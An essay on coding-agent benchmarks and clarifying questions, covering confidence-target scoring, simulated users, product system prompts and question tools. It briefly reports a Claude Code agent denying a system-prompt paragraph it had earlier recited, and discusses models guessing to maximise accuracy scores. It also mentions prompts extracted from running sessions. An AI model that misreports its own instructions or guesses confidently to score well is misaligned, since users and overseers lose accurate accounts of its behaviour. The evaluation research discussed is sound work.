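Observation 1 identifies the behaviour that scores best, which models don't necessarily adopt. Kalai and colleagues believe that scores influence what models do, because developers use them to choose data, designs and training methods throughout a model's development. That is a claim about how companies work, which a proof about graders can't settle.

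### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring of existing benchmarks instead of adding new tests for hallucination. A special test that rewards honesty has little influence, they argue, if a dozen better-known ones punish it. Their remedy is to print a confidence target *t* in the instructions for each task. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because the scoring works as follows:

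- A correct answer earns 1 point.
- "I don't know" earns 0.
- A wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

The penalty makes *t* the break-even point. A model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so the expected score is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, which is ordinary binary grading. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, as in the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper. The first version has 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two-thirds.

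Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. The new element is telling the model the penalty before it answers. If the penalty is hidden, its harshness determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. If each task states the penalty, one model can do best under every penalty by adjusting how readily it answers.

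The 2025 paper names SWE-bench as a candidate for this scoring rule. Setting *t* = 0.75 changes the result of the 500-task example. On the 450 clear tasks, both agents are 90% likely to be right and should answer, so each gains 405 points and loses 45 × 3 = 135, for a total of 270. On the 50 unclear tasks, the guesser averages 22.5 passes and 27.5 failures, for a score of 22.5 − 82.5 = −60. It therefore finishes with 210 points, while an agent that abstains on those tasks finishes with 270. A grader could apply the rule by treating an empty patch as "I don't know".

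In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated penalties would favour a simple technique against hallucination, again using SimpleQA, on four leading models of 2025. The model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The technique cut wrong answers in every model, but under plain accuracy it lowered all four scores. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61, GPT-5 from 0.49 to 0.42, Grok 4 from 0.49 to 0.36 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.37 to 0.34. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the technique raised all four scores, including Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the technique.

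The same experiment shows that stating the rule isn't enough to make models follow it well. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below 0 without the technique, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but they overestimated how often they were right.

Coding agents could have the same trouble with unclear tasks. An agent that never notices the second reading of the parser task will estimate its chance of success at near 90% and answer, whatever the target. Attempting the task twice would expose the ambiguity if one attempt returned None and the other raised an error, but not if both returned None.

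Training may reduce guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary scoring, which states no confidence target, is closer to everyday use, because real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model that follows a stated target perfectly may still have to work out how much a mistake would matter to the user.

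### Why a good question still earns nothing extra

Confidence targets reward an agent for holding back, but a good question does more than that. The *Nature* version writes the scoring in an equivalent form that makes the difference easy to see. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and any abstention earns *t*:

score = *g*(*r*) + *t* × [1 if *r* is an abstention, otherwise 0]

Suppose three agents attempt the parser task at *t* = 0.75. One submits an empty patch. Another asks, "Should the parser return None or raise an error?" The third asks which programming language the project uses, which it could have learned by opening any file. If the grader counts all three responses as abstentions, each earns 0.75. The formula has no term for whether the question was necessary or whether an answer would have helped. And since nobody replies, the second agent can't write the patch that,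 with an answer, it would have got right 90% of the time.

A question could even score lower than an abstention. The instruction that Kalai and colleagues suggest gives 0 points for an answer of "I don't know", but a grader that took this literally would treat a question as a wrong answer and deduct 3 points. Benchmark designers can avoid this by defining abstentions broadly enough to include questions, but bad questions would then escape the deduction along with good ones.

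*I-CALM* (2026), a paper on getting models to abstain when their confidence is low, notes that much of the research on abstention studies queries that are unanswerable, unsupported or underspecified, and treats abstention as the correct behaviour for all of them. Abstaining suits unanswerable queries because no reply from the user would help. For an underspecified task, it is the best response only when nobody is available to answer a clarifying question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete, and mention asking questions as one of several other ways to signal uncertainty.

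For a good question to raise an agent's score, the benchmark has to answer the question or grade it directly. ClarEval, by Li and colleagues, does both. Each task comes with a list of its missing facts and a script that pairs possible questions with replies. A simple program looks up the reply, so the same question always gets the same answer. GPT-4o rewrote the tasks and drafted the scripts, and three senior software engineers reviewed them. About 12% of the generated samples had to be thrown out or rewritten, work that a benchmark avoids by giving a single canned reply to every question.

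One of ClarEval's measures also penalizes interrupting the user, much like *k*. An agent gets full credit for a missing fact it obtains with its first question, 0.63 for one it obtains on the second turn and 0.5 on the third. The final score is the total credit divided by the number of missing facts. GPT5-Coder scored highest of eleven agents, at about 0.72. It recovered 95% of the missing requirements and took 1.5 turns on average for each one it recovered. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took 2.4 turns, often because it asked about one detail, waited for the reply and only then noticed that it needed another. All eleven agents were encouraged to ask, so these figures measure how well they ask, not how often they would ask unprompted.

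## The case for testing agents without a human

Benchmark designers leave people out mostly for reasons unrelated to clarifying questions. They want a test that others can repeat and that treats every model alike, which is harder to achieve when a person answers the model's questions.

### What the designers say

Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks that were too hard for existing models but had solutions that were easy to verify. Code suited them because unit tests can verify the solutions. They also describe SWE-bench as a "level playing field" for very different systems, from models that read a selection of files to agents that explore the code themselves. Because a full evaluation can take a lot of time and money, they offer the 300-task Lite subset for early systems. They use the phrase "minimal human intervention" to describe collecting new tasks, not running them. In their first experiments,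 the model received the issue and some files and wrote a patch in reply, so it had no later turn in which to read an answer to a clarifying question.

SWE-bench's maintainers now put more weight on an "apples-to-apples comparison" of language models, so they run every model in mini-SWE-agent with the same configuration, which they don't tune for higher scores. They warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of the harness aren't necessarily comparable.

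OSWorld's stated goal is "reliable, reproducible evaluation". Xie and colleagues criticize some earlier benchmarks for assuming a single solution for each task and marking down correct alternatives. Their scripts check the final state of the machine instead. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which builds on OSWorld, also rewards completing the task rather than following a recorded human demonstration.

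Some designers also want to measure what an agent can do alone. Xie and colleagues open their paper with agents that accomplish complex tasks "with minimal human interventions", and OpenHands recommends its automatic replies for testing that ability. Terminal-Bench's format fits the same aim. Each of its 89 tasks consists of an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). None of these parts provides replies to an agent's questions.

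None of these benchmark goals is an explicit argument against including a live human, so that argument has to come from working out how a live human would affect each one.

### What a live answerer would change

A snapshot can return a virtual machine to the same state before every run, but a person remembers earlier runs. Suppose one programmer answers questions about the parser task for ten models in a row. The programmer tells the first model to "raise an error". By the fifth, the programmer has seen where agents go wrong and adds that the error should include the line number. The fifth model may then pass partly because it came fifth. An interactive test should measure whether a model gets better answers by asking better questions, but this extra help has nothing to do with the model's questions. Fixed wording and a random order would reduce the problem, but a program could replace a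 person who may only read out prepared sentences.

The answerer may also give away the solution. Somebody who knows what the parser should do may also know how the project fixed it. If they answer "raise the same error as the JSON reader" instead of just "raise an error", they point the agent to code it can copy. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests coding agents on building whole projects from vague requests, warns that an uncontrolled user can leak implementation details or introduce new requirements. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), a conversational version of SWE-bench Verified, withholds the issue's comments from its simulated user because they could contain the solution. Both papers are about interactive benchmarks, so it is an inference that the same worry justifies leaving people out of SWE-bench.

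Automatic grading is a weaker reason to leave out the human than it seems. It replaces human judges, but a script can still grade a patch if someone answered the agent's questions, provided the answers agree with the hidden tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents, replaces "subjective and noisy human judgments" with a comparison of database states, even though every task is a conversation.

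The aim of measuring an agent alone has better support. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, includes tasks in which an agent helps a customer repair a phone's connection. The pass rate is around 20 percentage points lower when the customer has to press the buttons than when the agent controls everything itself. A score from only the tasks with a customer couldn't show whether an agent reasoned badly or communicated badly. Still, Barres and colleagues needed both conditions to find the gap, which reflects the difficulty of guiding another person's actions as well as the difficulty of asking.

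### The cost of live answers

Suppose a person gives one five-minute answer on each of 500 tasks.

500 tasks × 5 minutes = 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours per run

10 models × 3 runs × 2,500 minutes = 75,000 minutes, or 1,250 hours

That is about 31 weeks of full-time work for one comparison of ten models. The assumed five minutes is modest. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected people playing τ-bench customers to need 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations, or nine to ten minutes each. On SWE-bench, the person answering questions would first have to learn what each project's code is supposed to do.

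Agents needn't ask about every task, though. If they ask about only 50 of the 500, the total falls to 125 hours, which a large AI company could easily staff. But they would still have to wait for somebody to be free to answer each question.

Using a simulated user removes most of the cost. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) priced seven language models as simulated customers. Gemma-31B, the cheapest to meet a fairly strict standard of reliability, cost about $0.0175 per conversation. At that price, the example's 15,000 conversations would cost about $260, compared with about $2,760 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive of the seven. Conversations about code may be longer than conversations about refunds, but even at several times the price they would cost far less than 1,250 hours of a programmer's time, so cost alone no longer explains why an agent gets no answers.

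### How to build a simulated user

The less freedom a simulated user has, the more predictable its answers are, and the fewer questions it can deal with.

τ-bench gives it a lot of freedom. GPT-4 plays a customer of a shop or an airline and follows an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can have only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both sums. The agent has to draw this out of her, look up the order and apply the shop's rules. It passes if it returns the water bottle, changes nothing else and tells her both amounts.

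An answer key works only if each instruction leads to exactly one permitted outcome. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues rewrote instructions after trial runs, ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates. Mei Davis, a simulated customer, can't change her mind as real customers do without making the answer key wrong. Free conversation also lets the simulated customer volunteer facts too early, contradict the instruction or leave before the agent has finished.

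For Dialogue-SWEBench, King and Flanigan replaced each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with a short opening request that leaves out key details, and gave the agents a tool for messaging a simulated user. Llama 3.3 70B plays the user and can draw only on the full issue text, not the tests or the solution. Before the agent gets a reply, the same model checks the draft for invented facts and for claims to have run code, and rewrites it if necessary.

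King and Flanigan also tried a canned reply. On a sample of 50 tasks, they answered every message with "the user is not available" and compared the results with those from the normal simulated user:

| Model | User answers | "Not available" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 44% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 38% | 26% |

All four models did worse, though the smallest drop was five tasks out of 50, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The experiment shows that answers matter a great deal when information has been removed from the issue, but it can't show how often the original issues require them.

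Dialogue-SWEBench tests whether agents can recover text that its designers removed from an issue, and is less suited to doubts that the original issue left open. Suppose the original issue about the parser never mentions None or an error. The simulated user has no information beyond that issue, so it must either say it can't answer or make something up, whereas the person who reported the bug might know the answer.

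ICAE-Bench restricts the simulated user still further. Peng and colleagues start from a complete specification, hide some of its requirements and store them as records. The simulated user may return only these records. ClarEval's lookup program works in a similar way. Neither benchmark can give a useful answer to a sensible question that nobody foresaw, and a program that matches questions to records may not recognise unusual wording. The replies are also neater than a real client's would be, because each record clearly states one requirement.

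In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead check every answer the agent receives. Their 100 tasks come from paid jobs on the freelance platform Upwork. One model plays the client and has the complete requirements, and a supervisor model reviews each reply for accuracy and scope before the agent sees it. The agent must ask all its questions before it starts to code, because clients on long projects may not always be available. This rule suits most of the requirements but not all. In the original conversations where clients added requirements later, an average of 69.2% of the additions came in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came after that, when an agent in SWE-Clar could no longer ask questions.

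### How often simulated users make mistakes

Several teams have counted the errors. *AURA* (2025) reports a manual check of τ-bench's airline conversations, and Barres and colleagues measured errors in τ-bench's retail domain and their own telecom tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) extends the same family of tests to agents that search documents. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) covers agents that use tools on a user's behalf, and *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) looks at longer tasks in which the simulated user must follow steps in a set order.

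| Source | What counts as an error | How often |
|---|---|---|
| *AURA* | Any departure from the instruction | 11 of 50 conversations (22%) |
| Barres and colleagues, retail | Any error; critical error | 40%; 12% |
| Barres and colleagues, telecom | Any error; critical error | 16%; 6% |
| *τ-Knowledge* | An error that can make the task unsolvable | 4 of 194 conversations (2%) |
| *AppWorld-UL* | A wrong reply | 4 of 312 replies (1.3%) |
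| King and Flanigan | Any fault | 2.5% of 120 conversations; 17.5% without the checking step |
| *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* | A failed workflow | 137 of 500 (27%); 34 of 500 (7%) with the paper's own method |

The rates look very inconsistent, partly because the teams counted different things. An error rate of 1.3% per reply would put at least one error in about 12% of ten-reply conversations if the errors were independent. Many errors are also harmless. In the retail tasks, fewer than a third were critical.

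Tighter control of the simulated user seems to help. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has a mock phone whose settings limit what the customer can truthfully report. King and Flanigan's checking step cut faulty conversations from 17.5% to 2.5%. In the long workflows, half of the ordinary simulator's failures came from skipping steps, doing them out of order or switching to a fallback too early. The improved method removed most of these failures.

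Jain and Sandhu applied a stricter standard to the telecom tasks and got much worse results. Depending on the model, the simulated customer broke at least one rule in 22% to 75% of conversations. The most common fault across all their tasks was giving information before the agent asked for it. For example, one simulated customer began by giving a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request.

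When customers gave too much away, the pass rate fell by only about 4 points on average, compared with 52 points when they strayed from the goal. But in successful conversations with oversharing customers, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls. Oversharing may be the most damaging error for a benchmark meant to reward clarifying questions, because an agent that never asks gets the missing facts anyway.

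Designers can screen out faulty conversations. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses a judge to look for simulated callers who, for example, hang up in the same turn in which they give the agent vital information. Without this check, an agent could fail "through no fault of its own". Passing a task also doesn't prove that the simulated user behaved properly. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that using task success to judge the simulated user's behavior produces a false-positive rate of up to 64.7%, with the highest rate coming from one of the weaker user models.

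### Simulated customers and real ones

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

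Differences in the transcripts may explain this. Short messages made up 29.0% of the people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators tended to supply a full name, email address and order number at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. They were also more polite and complained less when the agent made a mistake. Four models built to imitate people or play roles gave success rates below the human figure, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, not realism.

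Their study is also evidence against automatic grading. Of the conversations that τ-bench's script marked as failures, people judged 70.6% to be successes, and of those it passed, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. Some of these people may have misjudged the company's rules, but that alone is unlikely to explain so much disagreement.

Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates with simulated customers could be either too low or too high. On the hardest of their 18 retail tasks, GPT-4o never succeeded with a simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. No fixed correction would repair both errors. The agent also succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of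 African American Vernacular English, so "real users" are not a single standard for checking a simulator.

People also make mistakes. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents succeeded in 61% of τ²-bench conversations with humans, or 75% excluding failures caused by users or the test environment. With simulated users, the success rate ranged from 7% to 70%.

All this evidence comes from customer service, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. A programmer who reports a bug has different habits from a passenger who wants a refund. King and Flanigan's check doesn't settle this, because their annotators judged whether the replies were faithful to the issue, not whether a developer would have written them.

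### What would settle the dispute

Critics can reply that repeatable simulated users now exist. King and Flanigan use an open-weights model, which anyone can download, and publish the simulator with the benchmark so that later teams can run the same one. In AppWorld-UL, the agent's score varied only from 39.2 to 44.5 when different models played the user. Critics can add that non-interactive scores also depend on software. SWE-bench's maintainers publish the harness's version number because a new version can change results, and they could do the same for a simulated user.

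Defenders of the current design can answer that adding a simulated user would make scores depend partly on the simulator. When Jain and Sandhu changed only the simulated customer, GPT-5.5's average score as the agent ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Seshadri and colleagues found a spread of nearly 9 points with GPT-4o as the agent. Even AppWorld-UL's range of 5.3 points is wider than the gap between the two best models on SWE-Clar, which scored 67% and 63%. Publishing the simulator's version number makes a result repeatable, but it doesn't make the simulator more like a person, and developers might tune their agents to its behavior.

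The defender's answer is strong for absolute scores, but leaderboards exist mainly to rank agents, and there is little evidence about rankings. These experiments change the user and keep the agent fixed, so they show that scores change but not whether the ranking does. If an easy-going simulator adds ten points to every agent's score, the ranking stays the same. The objection would hold if the ranking changed from one simulator to the next, or between simulators and people.

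Zhou and colleagues propose that researchers compare agents broadly with simulators, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and report whether the ranking holds. For coding, ten agents on 50 tasks with one five-minute answer each would take about 42 hours, the same as one full run in the earlier calculation. With 50 tasks, chance typically moves a pass rate near 50% by about 7 points, so the check would catch large reversals but not small ones.

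If models ranked in the same order whether they were given the full issue or had a conversation, leaving the human out would matter little. King and Flanigan's results suggest that the order may differ. With their own agent design, GPT-5-mini resolved 58.8% of the tasks and the larger GPT-5 resolved 58.0%, partly because GPT-5 asked many unnecessary questions and sometimes failed to follow up on a missing detail. With the standard OpenHands agent, though, GPT-5 resolved 47.5% and GPT-5-mini 34.3%. A fair comparison would therefore have to use the same agent design as well as the same simulated user.

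## The case that products and users decide how often agents ask

A third view holds that the benchmark format matters little, because an agent's readiness to ask depends on the product's instructions, the tools it provides and what customers want. This view starts from the observation that a company could sell an agent that never asks its customers anything, or one that asks constantly, whichever benchmarks it uses.

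This view is persuasive largely because a company can respond to complaints quickly. If customers complain that an agent interrupts too often, the company can rewrite a paragraph of instructions in the next update without retraining the model, and the model will receive that paragraph every time somebody uses the product. On this view, an agent guesses what the parser should do because its makers judged that most customers prefer a guess, and adding a simulated user to SWE-bench wouldn't change that judgment.

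### What coding products tell their models

A coding product starts each session with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. In February 2026, *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy*, by the software company nilenso, compared the system prompts of two coding agents that run in a terminal, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. nilenso worked largely from copies that people had extracted from running sessions. In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, a companion article written with nilenso, Breunig (2026) cautions that many products assemble their prompts from pieces to suit the task, so a copy shows only what one session received.

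Two published prompts are stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a starting prompt for developers building their own coding agents. Zed's *Leaked Prompts*, despite its title, is the official prompt for the agent in Zed's code editor.

| Prompt | Origin | When the agent should turn to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.2 | Copy quoted by nilenso | After doing everything it can alone |
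| Claude Code, early 2026 | Copy quoted by nilenso | When it needs clarification, wants to check an assumption or is unsure of a decision |
| Cursor CLI | Copy quoted by nilenso | When blocked; otherwise it states its assumptions and continues |
| Gemini CLI, interactive mode | Copy quoted by nilenso | Before significant actions beyond the clear scope of the request |
| Gemini CLI, non-interactive mode | Copy quoted by nilenso | It should avoid asking and use its best judgement |
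| Starting prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex | Published by OpenAI | When "truly blocked" |
| Zed's agent | Published by Zed | When the project doesn't contain the information, or going ahead would be risky |

These differences would matter in the parser task. The repository doesn't show whether the parser should return None or raise an error, so an agent following Zed's rule should ask. An agent that takes OpenAI's wording literally will make a reasonable assumption and carry on, because it can write either version in a few minutes and so isn't blocked in the ordinary sense. A rule that allows questions only when the agent is blocked therefore excludes many clarifying questions, much as OSWorld's credit for impossible tasks does.

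In the same starting prompt, OpenAI also instructs the agent to stop immediately and ask if it notices unexpected changes in the user's files. The prompt sets a lower threshold for asking where a mistake would do more damage, since overwriting someone's work is worse than choosing the wrong error behaviour.

### An absent user who was at the keyboard

*Proceed Without Asking*, Milco's July 2026 blog post, describes a Claude Code instruction opposite to the one in the early-2026 prompt. Milco was frustrated that an agent kept starting work nobody had approved. When Milco investigated, the agent produced a paragraph from its system prompt, which stated that the user was not watching and "cannot answer questions mid-task". It instructed the agent to proceed with reversible actions and stop only for destructive ones or real changes of scope.

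Milco was using manual mode and could have answered questions. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, and on Milco's work account the agent denied having the paragraph. But Milco then found the text in two places in Claude Code's program file. The program adds it to the prompt only under conditions that Milco couldn't identify. The report is good evidence that the text exists, and fair evidence that it reached one session with a user present. It is unknown how many other users received it.

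Anthropic publishes almost the same paragraph in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* and recommends it for "autonomous pipelines", where it is true that nobody can answer. The published version lets the agent stop when it needs input that only the user can provide. On paper, Anthropic separates this situation from the one it intends for its standard Claude Code prompt, "where a human watches and steers the work". Milco suspects an experiment on users, but outsiders could not distinguish that from a fault in the conditions.

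Most of the paragraph concerns asking permission ("Shall I…?") rather than asking what the user wants, but its premise, that the user can't answer, applies to both. A product that falsely tells an agent this during an attended session can put it in much the same position as an agent in a benchmark run. Milco's remedy was to add an instruction to a personal settings file, telling the agent that the user is watching and can answer at any moment.

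### How an agent puts a question to a user

An agent in a chat can always end its turn with a question. Many products also provide a question tool, which lets it ask in the middle of a task. Anthropic documents how Claude Code's version, AskUserQuestion, works for developers who build on it:

1. The model calls the tool with one to four questions, each with two to four possible answers.
2. The software pauses the run and passes the questions to the developer's application, which displays them.
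3. The user picks an answer or, if the application allows it, types a different one.
4. The application returns the answer to the model, which continues with the task.

For the parser, the user would see a question with two options, "Return None" and "Raise an error". The pause has no time limit, so an overnight run could wait until morning. The OpenHands canned reply solves the same problem in a benchmark. As an alternative, Anthropic lets the application save the session, shut down and resume when the answer arrives.

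The tool is available by default, but a developer who restricts the agent to a list of tools has to include it in that list. Subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a job, don't have it. So if the main agent hands the parser to a subagent, the subagent can't use the tool to ask the user about it.

Anthropic says questions are especially common in plan mode, where the agent explores the code and proposes a plan before changing anything. The user can therefore answer before the agent does work it might have to throw away. In January, GitHub (2026) added a plan mode to its Copilot CLI, with a new tool called `ask_user`, and described the mode as one of its most requested features. This suggests that many users will accept questions if they come early, although GitHub was promoting its own product and customers may have wanted the plan more than the questions.

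OpenAI's Codex has a similar tool, `request_user_input`. Rao's *Feat*, in a copy of the Codex source code, describes a first version that takes one to three questions, preferably one. *plan prompt*, a revision of the plan-mode instructions in the same copy, separates facts the agent can discover from preferences it can't. The agent should ask about preferences early and recommend a default. If the user doesn't answer, it proceeds with the default and records it as an assumption. At one stage the tool worked only in plan mode, and calling it from the default mode returned a notice that it was unavailable.

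Codex also has an interactive mode, which OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes as a full-screen session where the user watches the work and approves or rejects steps. An approval prompt might stop the agent from running a risky command, but it won't reveal that the user wanted an error instead of None unless the user reads the code and notices.

In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent's ability to ask questions depends on how the user starts it. In *Cursor python sdk use*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer ran the agent from a Python program and found that it never used its AskQuestion tool. The reply explains that the tool works in the editor and in recent versions of the CLI, but that runs started from a program automatically decline every question. In plan mode, the questions appear in a section of the plan headed "Pending your confirmation". A developer who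 counted tool calls in such runs would conclude that the agent never asks, even though it had tried to.

With some newer tools, an agent doesn't have to choose between waiting for an answer and guessing. Vaughan (2026), in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, describes questions that appear with a countdown. The countdown disappears once the user opens the question or starts to type. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that with this kind of tool, the model can continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. The agent could repair the parser's other faults while it waits for an answer about None.

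OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, lets each question expire after a set time between 30 seconds and an hour. The agent then receives "no_answer" and continues on its best judgement. Unlike Inspect's default message, which an agent could take as permission to choose, "no_answer" makes clear that the agent still doesn't know what the user wants.

### One model under different instructions

Instructions for the same model can differ widely, as OpenAI's prompts for GPT-5.2 show. The Codex CLI prompt tells the model to resolve the task on its own before coming back to the user. A prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* tells it to respond to ambiguous requests by asking up to three precise questions or by setting out two or three interpretations with their assumptions labelled.

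Anthropic offers developers a similar choice. One prompt in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has Claude infer the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear, and then take it. Another has Claude give information and recommendations until the user clearly requests a change. (The second makes the agent hold back, which isn't quite the same as asking.)

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would make assumptions, and warns that it may stop when users expect it to continue. The guide then supplies prompts that make the model more autonomous. One tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you..." as instructions to do the work. Another tells it to finish whatever the user has already authorised before asking anything.

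These guides come from people who can observe their models at scale, but they don't report how many questions the models asked with and without each prompt. Breunig's article does report an experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.5 attempted tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, once with Claude Code's system prompt and once with Codex's. With the Codex prompt, it read the documentation first and then implemented its solution in one go, while with the Claude Code prompt, it tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. It solved the selected tasks with both prompts.

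This result partly supports the product view, because the prompt changed how the agent worked in a way that a pass rate would have missed. It doesn't show that the prompt changed how often the agent asked questions, because the experiment measured workflow instead. The closest evidence is about abstention. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues gave it a short instruction to make its best guess, so a paragraph in a system prompt could plausibly have a similar effect on clarifying questions.

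### Why customers may want fewer questions

A user who delegates a task doesn't want to be consulted on every decision. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls the gaps between what a user wrote and what the work requires "unknowns", and Claude has to settle each one by its best guess of what the user wants. An agent that works for hours meets many of them. If it asked about ten and the user spent three minutes on each, including the time to recall what the agent was doing, the user would lose half an hour, partly on questions whose answers hardly matter.

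The user may also be away when the agent has a question. Anthropic describes people who watch Claude Code, redirect it "or step away entirely". Suppose a user starts the two-hour parser task at 11 p.m. and goes to bed. An agent that asks and waits gets its answer at 8 a.m. and finishes at 10. An agent that guesses finishes at 1 a.m., with the 45% chance of correct code from the earlier example. If the user finds at 8 a.m. that it chose the wrong reading, the agent can start again and also finish at 10. Guessing therefore loses nothing here except the effort of checking and possibly a wasted run.

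The calculation changes if the user is at the keyboard, because a ten-second answer then removes a 50% risk of wasting two hours. It also changes if the user merges the patch without checking it. The product can often detect whether the user is there, and the customer knows how carefully the work is reviewed, but a benchmark score includes neither fact. This is probably the best argument for leaving the decision to products.

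Some users have asked for the same automatic reply that benchmarks give. *Support fully autonomous mode for agent*, a 2024 feature request from the early days of OpenHands, proposes a checkbox that, while ticked, would make the system answer any request for human input by telling the agent to continue with whatever approach seems suitable. The user could let the agent work alone for a while and then untick the box. This is only one request, and the project labelled it low severity, but it shows that a user can want a canned reply.

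Human raters may also lead agents to guess instead of asking. Developers train models partly on human preferences. A rater compares two replies, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Suppose one reply is a finished parser that returns None and the other asks whether to return None or raise an error. The rater may well choose the finished code, because the question has produced nothing yet and the rater will never have to use the parser. Over many such comparisons, the model would learn to guess even if no benchmark rewarded guessing.

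That account is a plausible conjecture. WildBench's scoring instructions can't confirm it because they are for a language-model judge rather than human raters. Researchers could test it by showing raters each pair of replies twice, first on their own and then with the rest of the conversation, including the answer to the question and the final code. If raters preferred the reply with the question only after seeing the rest, their limited view would be the cause of the original preference. It would then be wrong to describe that preference as "what users want", because raters would be rewarding something that users regret.

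### When an agent can ask and doesn't

Anyone who argues that products and users decide how often agents ask has to explain why models that have a way to ask often don't use it. Sometimes the product is the reason, because the agent is a subagent without the question tool, the software declines its questions, or its instructions reserve questions for real obstacles. The instructions may also leave out when to ask. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 rarely calls a tool for sending messages to the user unless the system prompt specifies when to. That tool shows progress and results rather than collecting answers, but a question tool could go unused for the same reason.

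Other cases are harder to attribute to the product. sids, a programmer who replied to nilenso's comparison, used both companies' models in Pi, a coding agent with one very short prompt for all models. The difference in autonomy was still clear, so sids attributed it to training. This is one user's impression, but it fits what nilenso found in the prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for coding. That prompt is half the length of the GPT-5.2 prompt and has no sections on autonomy or ambition. OpenAI still presents the model as made for long-running tasks, so nilenso suspects that training now does what the instructions used to do. In *Weird system prompt artefacts*, nilenso also wonders whether Codex's push for autonomy serves a need of the model more than a need of its users.

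A defender of the product view can reply that companies also train models for their customers. For example, OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra readier to ask questions, even though the usual coding benchmarks give no credit for them. In its GPT-5.3-Codex guide, OpenAI recommends more autonomy or a "non-interactive" mode for evaluations, but adds that in actual use "more clarification may be desirable".

But the product's instructions aren't independent of tests either. OpenAI used internal evaluations to tune the starting prompt in that guide for qualities including "bias for action". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". If no user answers questions in those evaluations, they couldn't show whether the cut made Claude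 worse at asking.

Suppose an agent has a question tool, a prompt that encourages it to ask and a user available to answer, and it still returns None without asking. It may not have noticed that raising an error was also possible, and permission to ask wouldn't fix that. Or it may have noticed and guessed anyway, out of a habit it acquired in training. Customers' wishes and raters' choices could have produced that habit, but it could also have come from thousands of training tasks in which nobody was there to answer.

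## Whether benchmark tasks are complete enough to need no questions

A benchmark can reasonably give no credit for questions if the task description and repository together contain everything an agent needs, because asking would only waste steps. Two of the main coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the later SWE-Bench Pro, were designed with this condition in mind. SWE-bench Verified excludes unclear issues, and SWE-Bench Pro adds the missing information. OpenAI audited both in 2026 and found many tasks on which a correct solution could still fail.

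### Throwing out unclear issues

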